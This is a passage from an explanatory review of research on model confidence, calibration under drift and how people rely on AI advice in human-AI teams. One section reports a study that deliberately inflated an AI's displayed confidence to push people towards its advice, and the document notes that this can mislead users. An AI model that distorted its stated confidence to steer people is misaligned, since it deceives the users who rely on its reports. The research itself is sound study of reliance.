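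6. Fix the groups and windows before looking at the results. A daily test at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns, so an automatic alarm needs a method designed for repeated checks.

7. In an experiment with parallel runs, apply the formula in step 3 to the number of runs. Detecting a gap of 0.10 at one trial takes about 200 runs when accuracy is 50%, and 30 runs can reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.26. Tune the method on separate runs, and publish the average confidence, accuracy and Brier score for every trial. If the question is about the team, a person has to see the confidence before answering.

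## Testing how the team uses the model's confidence

A Brier score or a calibration gap compares the model's confidence with its correctness. Neither involves the person using the model, so good scores do not ensure a better team. She may ignore or misread the confidence. She may also know things the model does not, so confidence that is correct on average can be wrong in the cases where she disagrees with the model. If a rule merges her answer with the model's, the rule can also add errors.

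### What people do with the number

Overconfident advice sometimes helps. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people 32 questions with two possible answers in one of four tasks: dating a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or guessing from census data whether someone had a high income. Participants used a slider to mark their answer and how confident they were in it, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. They earned more for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones. The advice was presented as an AI's, but it was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

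People adjusted their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict when someone would adjust and by how much, then searched for the distortion of the advice that would most improve the predicted final answers. The chosen distortion kept every recommended label but raised the confidence, so even weak advice looked fairly sure. In a test with 50 new US participants per task, each randomly assigned to see the original or the distorted confidence, the distorted confidence improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it made final answers 8.5 percentage points more accurate on paintings and 1.7 points more accurate on cities.

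In the original data, the participants were right 64–73% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice was right 78–90% of the time. Almost anything that pushed them towards the advice would have helped, and the gains were larger on the two tasks with the best advice. In Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, by contrast, the calibrated AI helped most. Exaggerating confidence therefore relies on the advice being better than the person's own judgment and staying better. Drift can make the advice worse than that judgment, and the same exaggeration would then push people towards wrong answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

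Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether the format of the AI's confidence matters. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancerous, and answered each again after seeing the AI's answer. One group saw no confidence, a second saw the raw percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as frequencies, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 such images benign and 51 of those 72 would be benign. Participants alone were right 53% of the time, the AI 80%, and the final answers 67%.

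If people use the AI's confidence, they should switch to its answer more often when its confidence is high. Only the group shown confidence as a frequency did so. In the groups shown a percentage, calibrated or not, switching had no detectable relation to confidence. This is weak evidence that calibration makes no difference, because each group had only about 12 people and calibration lowered the AI's average confidence only from 88% to 80%. It is better evidence that people find percentages hard to act on.

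Showing confidence as frequencies still did not protect participants from bad advice. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and 8 of 18 with no confidence shown, and the differences among the four groups were well within chance. Part of the explanation is that the AI made one of its three mistakes with 94% raw confidence, on a cancer that 86% of participants had recognised unaided. Those participants would have given up the right answer if they had followed the AI's confidence.

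Another possibility is to correct for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, people making decisions under risk treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a parameter for US respondents under which a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like 17%. The paper reverses this distortion by displaying a figure that people should perceive as the model's actual probability. In its rain experiment, 30 people per version saw 20 forecasts each and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Ordinary calibration reduced the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the forecasts closely only when the correction was added. The same was true in a loan-approval task, and people's stated trust did not change. Following forecasts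 more closely does not always improve decisions, because the forecasts may be bad. A system that displays altered figures also needs to record the original ones, or a later calibration check will measure the display instead of the model.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations did not help. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and to 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

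Feedback may matter more than the format in which confidence is shown. Vodrahalli and colleagues and Cao and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so they measured how people respond to an AI whose record they cannot check. The 200 participants in *Learning to Trust* learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. At first, they treated a confidence of 50% as if it meant about 65%. With an overconfident AI, they correctly judged whether it was right in 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten, out of 50. This improvement took about nine minutes, but it depended on immediate, reliable answers, which few deployed teams have.

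### Calibrating within levels of the person's confidence

Suppose the flood model gives "water" 70% confidence on 200 tiles, and 140 of them are water, so it is perfectly calibrated on these tiles. Before seeing the model's output, the analyst looked at the same tiles. She leaned towards water on 100 of them, and 90 of those are water. She leaned towards land on the other 100, and 50 of those are water. The model's 70% is therefore 20 points too low where she agrees with it and 20 points too high where she disagrees, which is where she most needs its confidence to be accurate.

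Because calibration depends on how one groups the cases, the flood model passes when the 200 tiles form one group and fails when the analyst's leaning splits them. Nalisnick and colleagues extend their definition to predictors that use information beyond the grouping. If $g$ is the predictor's output and $\Phi$ the group, the requirement is

$$P(y \mid g, \Phi) = P(y \mid g)$$

Once we know the output, learning the group should not change the probability of any label. Here it changes the probability from 70% to either 90% or 50%.

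Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this problem can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. They call a decision rule monotone if higher confidence, whether the person's or the model's, never makes the person less willing to choose "water". They prove that in some situations every monotone rule is worse than the best rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

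To see how, suppose we add 200 tiles on which the model gives "water" 60%. Of the 100 where the analyst leaned towards water, 55 are water, and of the 100 where she leaned towards land, 65 are. In total, 120 of the 200 are water, so the model is calibrated here too. Suppose also that false alarms are harmful enough that she should mark a tile as water only if the chance is above 60%. When she leans towards land, she should then accept the model's "water" at 60% confidence (65 of 100 are water) and reject it at 70% (50 of 100). She would not find this rule if she assumed that higher confidence in "water" always makes water more likely.

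The remedy is to make the two confidences agree in direction. Let $b$ be the model's confidence in "water" and $h$ the analyst's. The model is aligned with her, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if for nearly all cases

$$P(\text{water} \mid h, b) - P(\text{water} \mid h', b') \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal. With a tolerance $\alpha$, and a value of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the best monotone rule falls short of the optimal rule by at most $2.5\alpha$ under their bound. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows that, under perfect alignment, the optimal rule needs only one cut-off on the model's confidence for each level of the person's confidence.

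Calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to produce alignment. One method sorts the past cases at each level by the model's confidence, divides them into equal-sized bins, and replaces the confidence in each bin with the observed frequency. In the flood example, the analyst would see 90% on the tiles where she leaned towards water and 50% where she leaned towards land. The method needs more data as the number of levels grows, and halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases. The analyst must also record her judgement before she sees the model's, so the method cannot help with tiles she never opens. The correction depends on her as much as on the model, so a new analyst, or the same one after more training, would need a new correction.

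The first evidence for the remedy was indirect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. They scored people and AI by how well their confidence ranked the cases. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. On the census task, where alignment was worst, people with advice scored 79.9% and the AI 80.0%. The four tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked for caution.

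In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, saw the AI's confidence that it was red, and could guess again. The AI was perfectly calibrated by construction, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When players started with the worse guess, those in the two better-aligned groups were more likely to switch to the better one than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 0.15 in probability. However, these groups differed in the evidence players saw as well as in alignment. A fourth group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated on data from 302 other players. The largest violation of alignment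 fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the chance of ending on the better guess rose by only 0.02, whether players had started with the better or the worse one. That 0.02 is the most direct estimate so far of the benefit of recalibration. The researchers expect a larger gain with finer bins or more data, but nobody has yet shown one.

### Merging two answers into one

When a rule combines the person's answer with the model's, the person no longer has to interpret the model's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues study whether the combined prediction stays calibrated. They assume that the model and the person are each calibrated for some grouping of the cases, and that the person gives only a label, which behaves like a random draw from her internal probabilities. They prove that the best possible rule based on her label and the model's full output stays calibrated for the model's groups but, under fairly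 mild conditions, not for hers.

The loss happens because a label contains less information than the belief behind it. Suppose an analyst, but not the model, can tell apart two equally common kinds of tile, one that is water 90% of the time and one that is water 60% of the time. She labels 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second "water", and the combining rule receives the same label in both cases. If the model adds no information, the best confidence the rule can attach to her "water" is (0.9² + 0.6²)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 78%, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

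Nalisnick and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a simulation with two clues, each with four levels, one available to the person and one to the model. The combined answer had a calibration error of zero for the model's groups, but for the person's groups the error was 0.090 when the clues overlapped and 0.144 when they were independent. Independent clues can still help despite the larger error, because a person who sees something different has more to add. The team can recover some of what is lost by asking the person for several answers to the same case, or by calibrating the model within her groups beforehand, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

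The common rule that multiplies the model's confidence by the person's record has a further weakness. That record is a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. Suppose the model gives "water" 60%, the analyst also calls "water", and her record shows 80% accuracy on both labels. The combined confidence is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857$$

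If her accuracy has since drifted to 60%, perhaps because the new images are hazier, the correct figure is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692. The team is overconfident by more than 16 points even though the model's calibration has not changed. The outdated record also causes errors when the two disagree. If she calls "land" and the model gives 60% for "water", her old record puts the probability of "land" at 73%, but her current accuracy puts it at 50%. A team that merges answers therefore has to monitor the model, track the calibration of the combined confidence, and keep the person's accuracy record up to date.

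The rule also goes wrong when its independence assumption fails. If the model and the analyst rely on the same evidence, the rule counts it twice. In the extreme case, the model already uses all the information in the image and the analyst sees only that image. Her answer of "water" then adds nothing, so the correct probability stays at 60%, but the rule still gives 85.7%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that whenever a model outputs the true probabilities and a person sees only the same input, the rule makes those probabilities wrong if the person's answers are at all informative. The flood analyst's case is worse still because she sees the model's proposed label before answering, which can make her answer depend on the model's even when her own evidence is different.

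Improving the model's calibration can therefore make the combined answer worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, a dataset in which 145 people made 28,997 classifications of images into 16 categories. They varied a model's calibration with temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all its probabilities using one adjustable parameter, and combined each version with a human label. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictor. An underconfident model probably does better here because its underconfidence offsets the rule's double counting of evidence.

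They then used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with patient details, to vary what the person knows. The "people" in this experiment were other classifiers. When the simulated person saw only age, sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated image model gave the best combined accuracy, calibration error and log loss. When the simulated person used the same image and network as the model, the worst-calibrated model gave the best accuracy. With both the image and the patient details, the third-best-calibrated model was best. The researchers repeated the test with seven kinds of damage to the simulated person's answers, such as random errors and a habit of over-diagnosing one condition. The pattern for calibration error and log loss held in 55 of 56 comparisons. These results suggest testing the combined answer again after every recalibration of the model, especially when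 person and model look at the same data. (Delegation avoids merging, but the same paper proves that whatever decides who answers must then be finely calibrated itself.)

### Measuring the team

The obvious test is whether the team is more accurate than the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Studies often emphasise the comparison with the unaided person, which is an easier standard to meet.

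| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities (same study) | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm (same study) | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Income (same study) | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Skin lesions (Cao and colleagues) | 53% | 80% | 67% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 37.0% | about 76% | 49.8% |

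The figures for the first four tasks come from data Vodrahalli and colleagues collected before they distorted the advice. In every row, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The participants were mostly amateurs with no special information, so the table does not show that experts would do the same. The table also shows why an evaluation needs all three columns. Drift can change whether the person or the AI is better, so the team has to keep measuring both. To make this possible, the person must sometimes answer before seeing the model's output.

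Accuracy alone does not show where a gain or loss comes from. For that, an evaluator can separate helpful changes of mind (from wrong to right) from harmful ones (from right to wrong). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use two rates in their card game. Applied to accuracy, $\theta_0$ is the chance that a person who was wrong at first ends up right, and $\theta_1$ is the chance that a person who was right at first stays right. If her initial accuracy is $a$, then

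$$\text{team accuracy} - a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 - a\,(1-\theta_1)$$

The first term is the help and the second is the harm. For an expert with $a=0.9$, correcting half of her mistakes gains five points, but losing just 5% of her right answers takes away 4.5, leaving a net gain of 0.5 points. A novice with $a=0.5$ and the same two rates would have a net gain of 22.5 points. The same AI can therefore appear very helpful in a trial with students but add almost nothing for experts in a hospital.

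In the skin-lesion study, participants disagreed with the AI 375 times. The AI was right in 289 of these cases, and participants switched to its answer in 154 (53%). It was wrong in the other 86, and they switched in 46 (also 53%). Across the four displays combined, participants showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% only because the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it. If drift had made it usually wrong in those cases, the same behaviour would have lowered their accuracy.

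When the model handles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person, the useful measure is the error of the whole system at each level of automation. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a paper at the 2024 medical-imaging conference MICCAI, define it as

$$\mathrm{JRC}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of cases the model answers, starting with those it is most confident about. $R_m$ and $R_h$ are the errors of the model and the person, each as a share of all cases. Older measures leave out the cases a model passes to the person, so a model seems to do best by answering nothing.

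Suppose the flood model makes 100 errors on 1,000 tiles: 60 in the 200 tiles with the lowest confidence, 25 in the next 200, and 15 in the remaining 600. The analyst would make 30, 20 and 30 errors in the same three groups.

| Tiles the analyst takes | Model's errors | Analyst's errors | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 200 least confident | 40 | 30 | 7% |
| 400 least confident | 15 | 50 | 6.5% |
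| All 1,000 | 0 | 80 | 8% |

The best division gives her 400 tiles. Beyond that, she makes more mistakes on easy tiles than she prevents. The table also shows that giving her the second 200 tiles removes only five errors, which may not be worth an afternoon of her time.

Konuk and colleagues applied this measure to ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, which 66 doctors assessed. They also used joint F1, which balances missed cancers against false alarms. At their best settings, the joint systems outperformed both the doctors and the models alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, joint F1 was about 4% higher than for either alone, and the joint systems used 75% less of the doctors' time. At unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, the best division of cases gave more to doctors, so a cut-off chosen on the original data may not suit a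 new setting.

Calibration error was a poor guide to which model performed best when combined with doctors. On familiar data, a temperature-scaled model had about twice the calibration error of an ensemble of networks (0.053 against 0.027) but gave the best joint result. The differences in joint performance were small, however. Konuk and colleagues combined assessments that doctors had already made, so their results do not show how doctors might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases. They also report each model with whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint risk, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

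### Adjusting requests for help to the person's trust

A system can also try to influence how much the person relies on it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. Each participant worked through 50 pictures of animals and vehicles with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each picture, the classifier either requested help or indicated that it needed none. The participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over, then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust in it.

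In the first round, the classifier requested help when its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time she took over without one. In the second round, one neural network predicted her trust from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence, and her responses to earlier requests. Another network used that prediction to decide when to request help.

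Eight HRL employees took part in each round. Each worked with two versions of the classifier, one using its ordinary output probability as confidence and the other using a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right. In the first round, the team was right 95% of the time with the trained confidence and 90% with the ordinary one, and participants reported 34% higher trust in the trained version. They left an average of 2.4 of the classifier's ten mistakes uncorrected with the trained version and 4.75 with the ordinary one. They took over unnecessarily an average of 4.1 times with the trained version, compared with 9.4 with the ordinary one. The second round gave similar results, with 52% higher trust in the trained version.

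Both versions adapted their requests to the person, so the experiment shows the value of a better confidence estimate within a system that adapts, not whether adapting helps. Calibration had small effects in the studies of displayed confidence, and three things may explain the difference. The trained network separated right labels from wrong ones much better, whereas calibration often only rescales the same ranking. The system also used the confidence to decide when to request help, so people could benefit without interpreting a percentage. Finally, almost anyone can recognise a truck, so a request for help nearly always went to someone who knew the answer.

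All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with experience of AI, and they could review the classifier's performance after every picture. Under the first-round threshold rule, a tired or overloaded person who ignores requests will get fewer of them, even if the classifier's accuracy is falling. A short session would not reveal this weakness.

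## What drift does to confidence and to reliance

Most of the team experiments described so far used one kind of case throughout. A team that expects drift also has to find out how far the model's confidence departs from its accuracy when conditions change, and whether the person notices. It can learn some of this before deployment.

### Testing for drift before deployment

Models are usually tested on a random split of a dataset, so the test cases come from the same places and dates as the training cases. A model can do well on such a test and still be overconfident next year. The flood team could instead train on images from 2022 to 2024, fit any confidence correction on early 2025, and test on late 2025. To test for changes of place or equipment, it could hold out a whole river basin or satellite. The team should report results for each held-out site separately, because models that do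 best in one setting can do worst in another, and an average across sites would hide this. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes OODSelect, an algorithm that finds such cases. It compares thousands of models and picks out the examples in the new setting that the best models from the old setting get wrong.

A held-out site shows the effect of only one change at one severity. Graded corruption tests several severities: the team adds haze, blur or noise to its test images at different strengths and computes the calibration gap at each. If the gap above the analyst's 80% cut-off is 2 points in light haze and 15 points in thick haze, the team knows roughly when to stop relying on the cut-off. The correct labels stay known because haze does not change whether a tile is water, but for the same reason this test cannot imitate concept drift.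 To imitate concept drift, the team has to relabel old cases under a new rule, and to imitate label shift, it can discard most of the water tiles.

A replay runs the model through past cases in date order, including known disruptions such as a change of sensor, and releases each correction only when it would have arrived in actual use. If the team plans to retrain or recalibrate the model during use, the replay has to include those steps.

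The evaluation should also vary the human partner. The team can fit a correction or a combining rule on some analysts' records and test it on a different analyst's. Recorded answers cannot show how people react to the model, so some analysts should work through a live session in which the model's confidence stops matching its accuracy halfway through.

### Calibration on familiar data is a poor guide

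Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the best-known use of graded corruption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). In Criteo, a set of 37 million advertisements that people had or had not clicked on, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones.

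They compared ordinary networks with several ways of improving confidence. The single parameter in temperature scaling is a constant $T$ that divides the model's raw scores $z$ before they become probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the chosen label, and the evaluator picks the value that best fits a set of familiar cases. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many passes. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starts. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset, followed by the 75th percentile.

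| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Criteo | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar photographs and mild distortions, but its error rose steeply as the distortion grew. On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, its ECE was at least 0.180. It was still better than no correction on photographs, but worse than no correction on the advertising data. Temperature scaling uses one constant fitted to familiar cases, so the correction does not adjust when a case is unfamiliar. An ensemble may adjust, because its members' predictions tend to differ on strange images, and averaging them lowers the confidence.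 Five members gave most of the benefit. Size does not explain the ensemble's advantage, since networks with twice as many filters did no better under moderate or severe distortion.

Ensembles were still very overconfident in harder tests. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

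### Realistic changes in images

Results on artificially damaged images do not always hold for real changes. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues tested more realistic shifts on eight image tasks. They trained 420 models, using five training methods and a range of network designs, and applied ten ways of correcting confidence after training. The medical test images were chest X-rays from another collection, mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and retina photographs from France and India for models trained on American ones. The other tasks used wildlife pictures from new locations, sketches and clip art for models trained on photographs, and, in two datasets, new subtypes of familiar categories.

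The correction that worked best for single models was fitted partly on pictures unrelated to the task. The researchers added photographs of textures to the familiar images used for fitting, about one texture for every ten familiar images. No label is right for a texture, so they assigned every label equal probability on those photographs, then fitted the temperature to the combined set. This gave the most consistent calibration under shift, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

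Energy-based calibration, which computes a separate temperature for each image, had done best in earlier tests on corrupted images, but it was the only method that used unrelated images. In this comparison, plain temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same unrelated images. Another method designed for shift adjusts the temperature according to how far an image is from familiar ones. It helped on mammograms, made some results on tissue slides worse, and had little effect on several other datasets.

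On five of the eight datasets, methods that improved calibration under shift by using the texture pictures tended to worsen it on familiar images. Temperature scaling does this because the model is too confident about textures, so including them raises $T$, which lowers confidence on every image. Suppose the flood model gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in summer and 80% in winter. Raising $T$ from 1 to 1.5 turns 90% into 81%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from +10 points to +1 in winter but goes from zero to −9 in summer. Every tile that used to have between 80% and 89% confidence now falls below the analyst's cut-off, so she has to open those tiles all year. Whether this is worth it depends on how much of the year looks like winter and how much harm a missed error does.

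A team that cannot correct a model's confidence after training can change how it trains the model. Combining slightly softened training labels with a penalty on extreme confidence gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On two of them, the ECE was half that of standard training. After correction, though, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

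Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated under shift, whichever correction was used. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further. The best procedure was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member and then average their predictions. Adding the texture pictures often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the pictures lower it too far. These results cover changes in the images and in how common each label is, so they give no reason to expect the same methods to help when the correct label for the same image changes.

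### When the model answers less

A model that can leave cases unanswered may appear better calibrated after drift because it answers fewer of them. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found an extreme example in software for search-and-rescue robots. They tested two models on simulated pictures of a disaster arena and on photographs of the real arena. One model, a version of the image-recognition system YOLO, marks and labels regions of a picture and leaves the other pixels blank.

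YOLO's ECE fell from 0.448 on the simulated images to 0.035 on the real ones, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. But the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%, and both metrics ignore unlabelled pixels. They also exclude labelled pixels whose true class was not grass, gravel or wood. The number of correctly labelled pixels counted per image fell from about 5,600 to 3,000, out of more than 900,000.

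The published breakdown suggests a more specific cause than general caution. In simulation, most of the labelled pixels belonged to one search-and-rescue class, S100, which the scoring could never count as correct terrain. On the real images, S100 was still the most common label, but its share of all pixels fell from 5.2% to 0.5%, which accounts for about nine tenths of the drop in labelled pixels. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore come from YOLO assigning S100 less often.

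The same thing could happen with the flood map. Suppose that, of 1,000 tiles, 800 are easy and the model has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on them, while 200 are hard and it has 70% confidence and 40% accuracy. If the model answers everything, its ECE is 0.06. If it leaves tiles below 80% confidence blank, its ECE is zero. If haze then raises the number of hard tiles to 500, the ECE is still zero, but half the map is blank. Reporting the share of tiles answered (80%, then 50%) beside the ECE shows the change. It is also useful to report correct answers as a share of all tiles, because the analyst has to supply the rest.

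Argüello Ron and colleagues also show that a correction fitted before deployment can do harm. Temperature scaling fitted on simulated images reduced YOLO's ECE in simulation from 0.448 to 0.201 but raised it on real images from 0.035 to 0.642. YOLO was right about nearly every real pixel it labelled, but the correction lowered its average confidence to roughly 34%. The other model, a terrain classifier that labels every patch it receives, was overconfident by a similar amount in both settings. Corrections fitted in simulation worked for it on the real images, where temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.403 to 0.067. A correction can therefore still work after the inputs change if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays about the same, which the team can check only with labelled cases from the new setting. The study used 52 simulated and 72 real test images from one arena, so it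 can show that these failures occur but not how common they are.

### Language models

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading the probabilities it gives to the words (or tokens) of its answer, or sampling several answers and seeing how well they agree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies comparing these signals have reached different conclusions, and shows that the way researchers measure them can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. A team that compares confidence before and after drift should therefore use the same signal and scoring method both times.

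*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared calibration on familiar and shifted benchmarks. In one version of the test, the model answered each question several times, and its confidence was the average of the percentages it gave in the attempts that reached the most common answer. The ECE was 17.6% on the familiar benchmarks and 30.5% on the shifted ones. A fine-tuning method called CalibSFT reduced these to 9.7% and 18.2%. The error on shifted questions was still almost twice as large, so a calibration test on familiar questions would still have underestimated it.

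*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models answering scientific questions put almost all the probability on a single answer token. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because the differences between the raw scores are too large to contain useful information about calibration. These token probabilities would also be a poor warning of drift, since confidence close to 100% on every question does little to distinguish the ones that have become harder.

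The wording of the request for confidence can also change the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the prompts while holding the question and answer fixed. Stated confidence stayed very stable when the answer prompt was reworded, scoring 0.986 on the paper's robustness measure. When the confidence prompt was changed, for example from "probability" to "certainty" or from a percentage to a verbal scale, the score was lower, at 0.913. If a developer edits the confidence prompt, a cut-off chosen under the old wording may need retesting.

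Providers can also update a hosted model without changing its name or interface. There seems to be little direct evidence on how such updates affect calibration. But if an update replaced the more accurate of the two equally confident models in Sánchez's chart-reading quiz with the less accurate one, a monitor that tracked only confidence would miss the drop in accuracy. A team can stay on a named version where the provider allows it, and can keep a fixed set of cases with known answers to rerun whenever the version or the prompt changes. Because both versions answer the same questions, the comparison needs fewer cases than two separate samples would. The set needs new cases from time to time, or it will miss changes in the team's work.

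### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

People might make up for some of the model's failures if they relied on it less when the inputs became unfamiliar. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They used two datasets for predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and one for guessing a person's profession from a short biography. They created unfamiliar cases by, for example, training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

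In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases. They also agreed less often with its wrong answers, which suggests some ability to resist bad advice, and not only that the AI's answers were worse and so matched people's own views less often. In the profession task, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases. Teams did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three datasets. On unfamiliar cases about defendants, the difference narrowed, mainly because the AI had become worse, and teams occasionally did slightly better than the AI. Letting people change the inputs and see how the AI's prediction changed made them rate the AI as more useful but did not improve their decisions.

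*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also studied reliance under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people in that study relied on the model more on unfamiliar inputs, where it performed worse. Given this and the results of Liu and colleagues, a team cannot assume that people will become more careful when they need to. How people respond may depend on whether they can see what makes a case unusual and feel able to judge it themselves.

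More recent experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements* point to a related problem when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. Participants adjusting an AI's numerical predictions should have made larger changes on the unfamiliar cases, but they treated the two kinds too similarly. Their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, warnings on unfamiliar cases reduced this error by 35%, notes marking familiar cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. Gradual drift creates this kind of mixture. But the warnings and notes depend on knowing which inputs lie outside the training data, so they would not help when the inputs look normal and the correct answers have changed.

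### Trust after confident errors

A person who does notice the model's errors may then trust it too little. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants judged 60 answers from a simulated AI. For each answer, they saw the AI's confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. One group saw the AI behave normally throughout, while another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with 70–100% confidence, then 45 normal ones.

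The five confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5, the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%, and later earnings from 5.2 cents per question to 4.0. A third group saw five right answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned 4.2 cents per question, almost as little as the group that saw confident errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. People earned 5.3 cents per question after no such errors, 4.8 after one and 2.9 after nine. The group that saw nine errors later became better at judging the AI, with 72% of judgements correct up to question 40 and 84% after it. Yet their average bet rose only from 5.6 cents to 5.8, so they had mostly relearned how to read the AI's confidence but were still reluctant to bet on it. Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors were all in mathematics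 or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Similarly, a flood analyst who sees the model make confident mistakes on snow might start checking more city tiles too.

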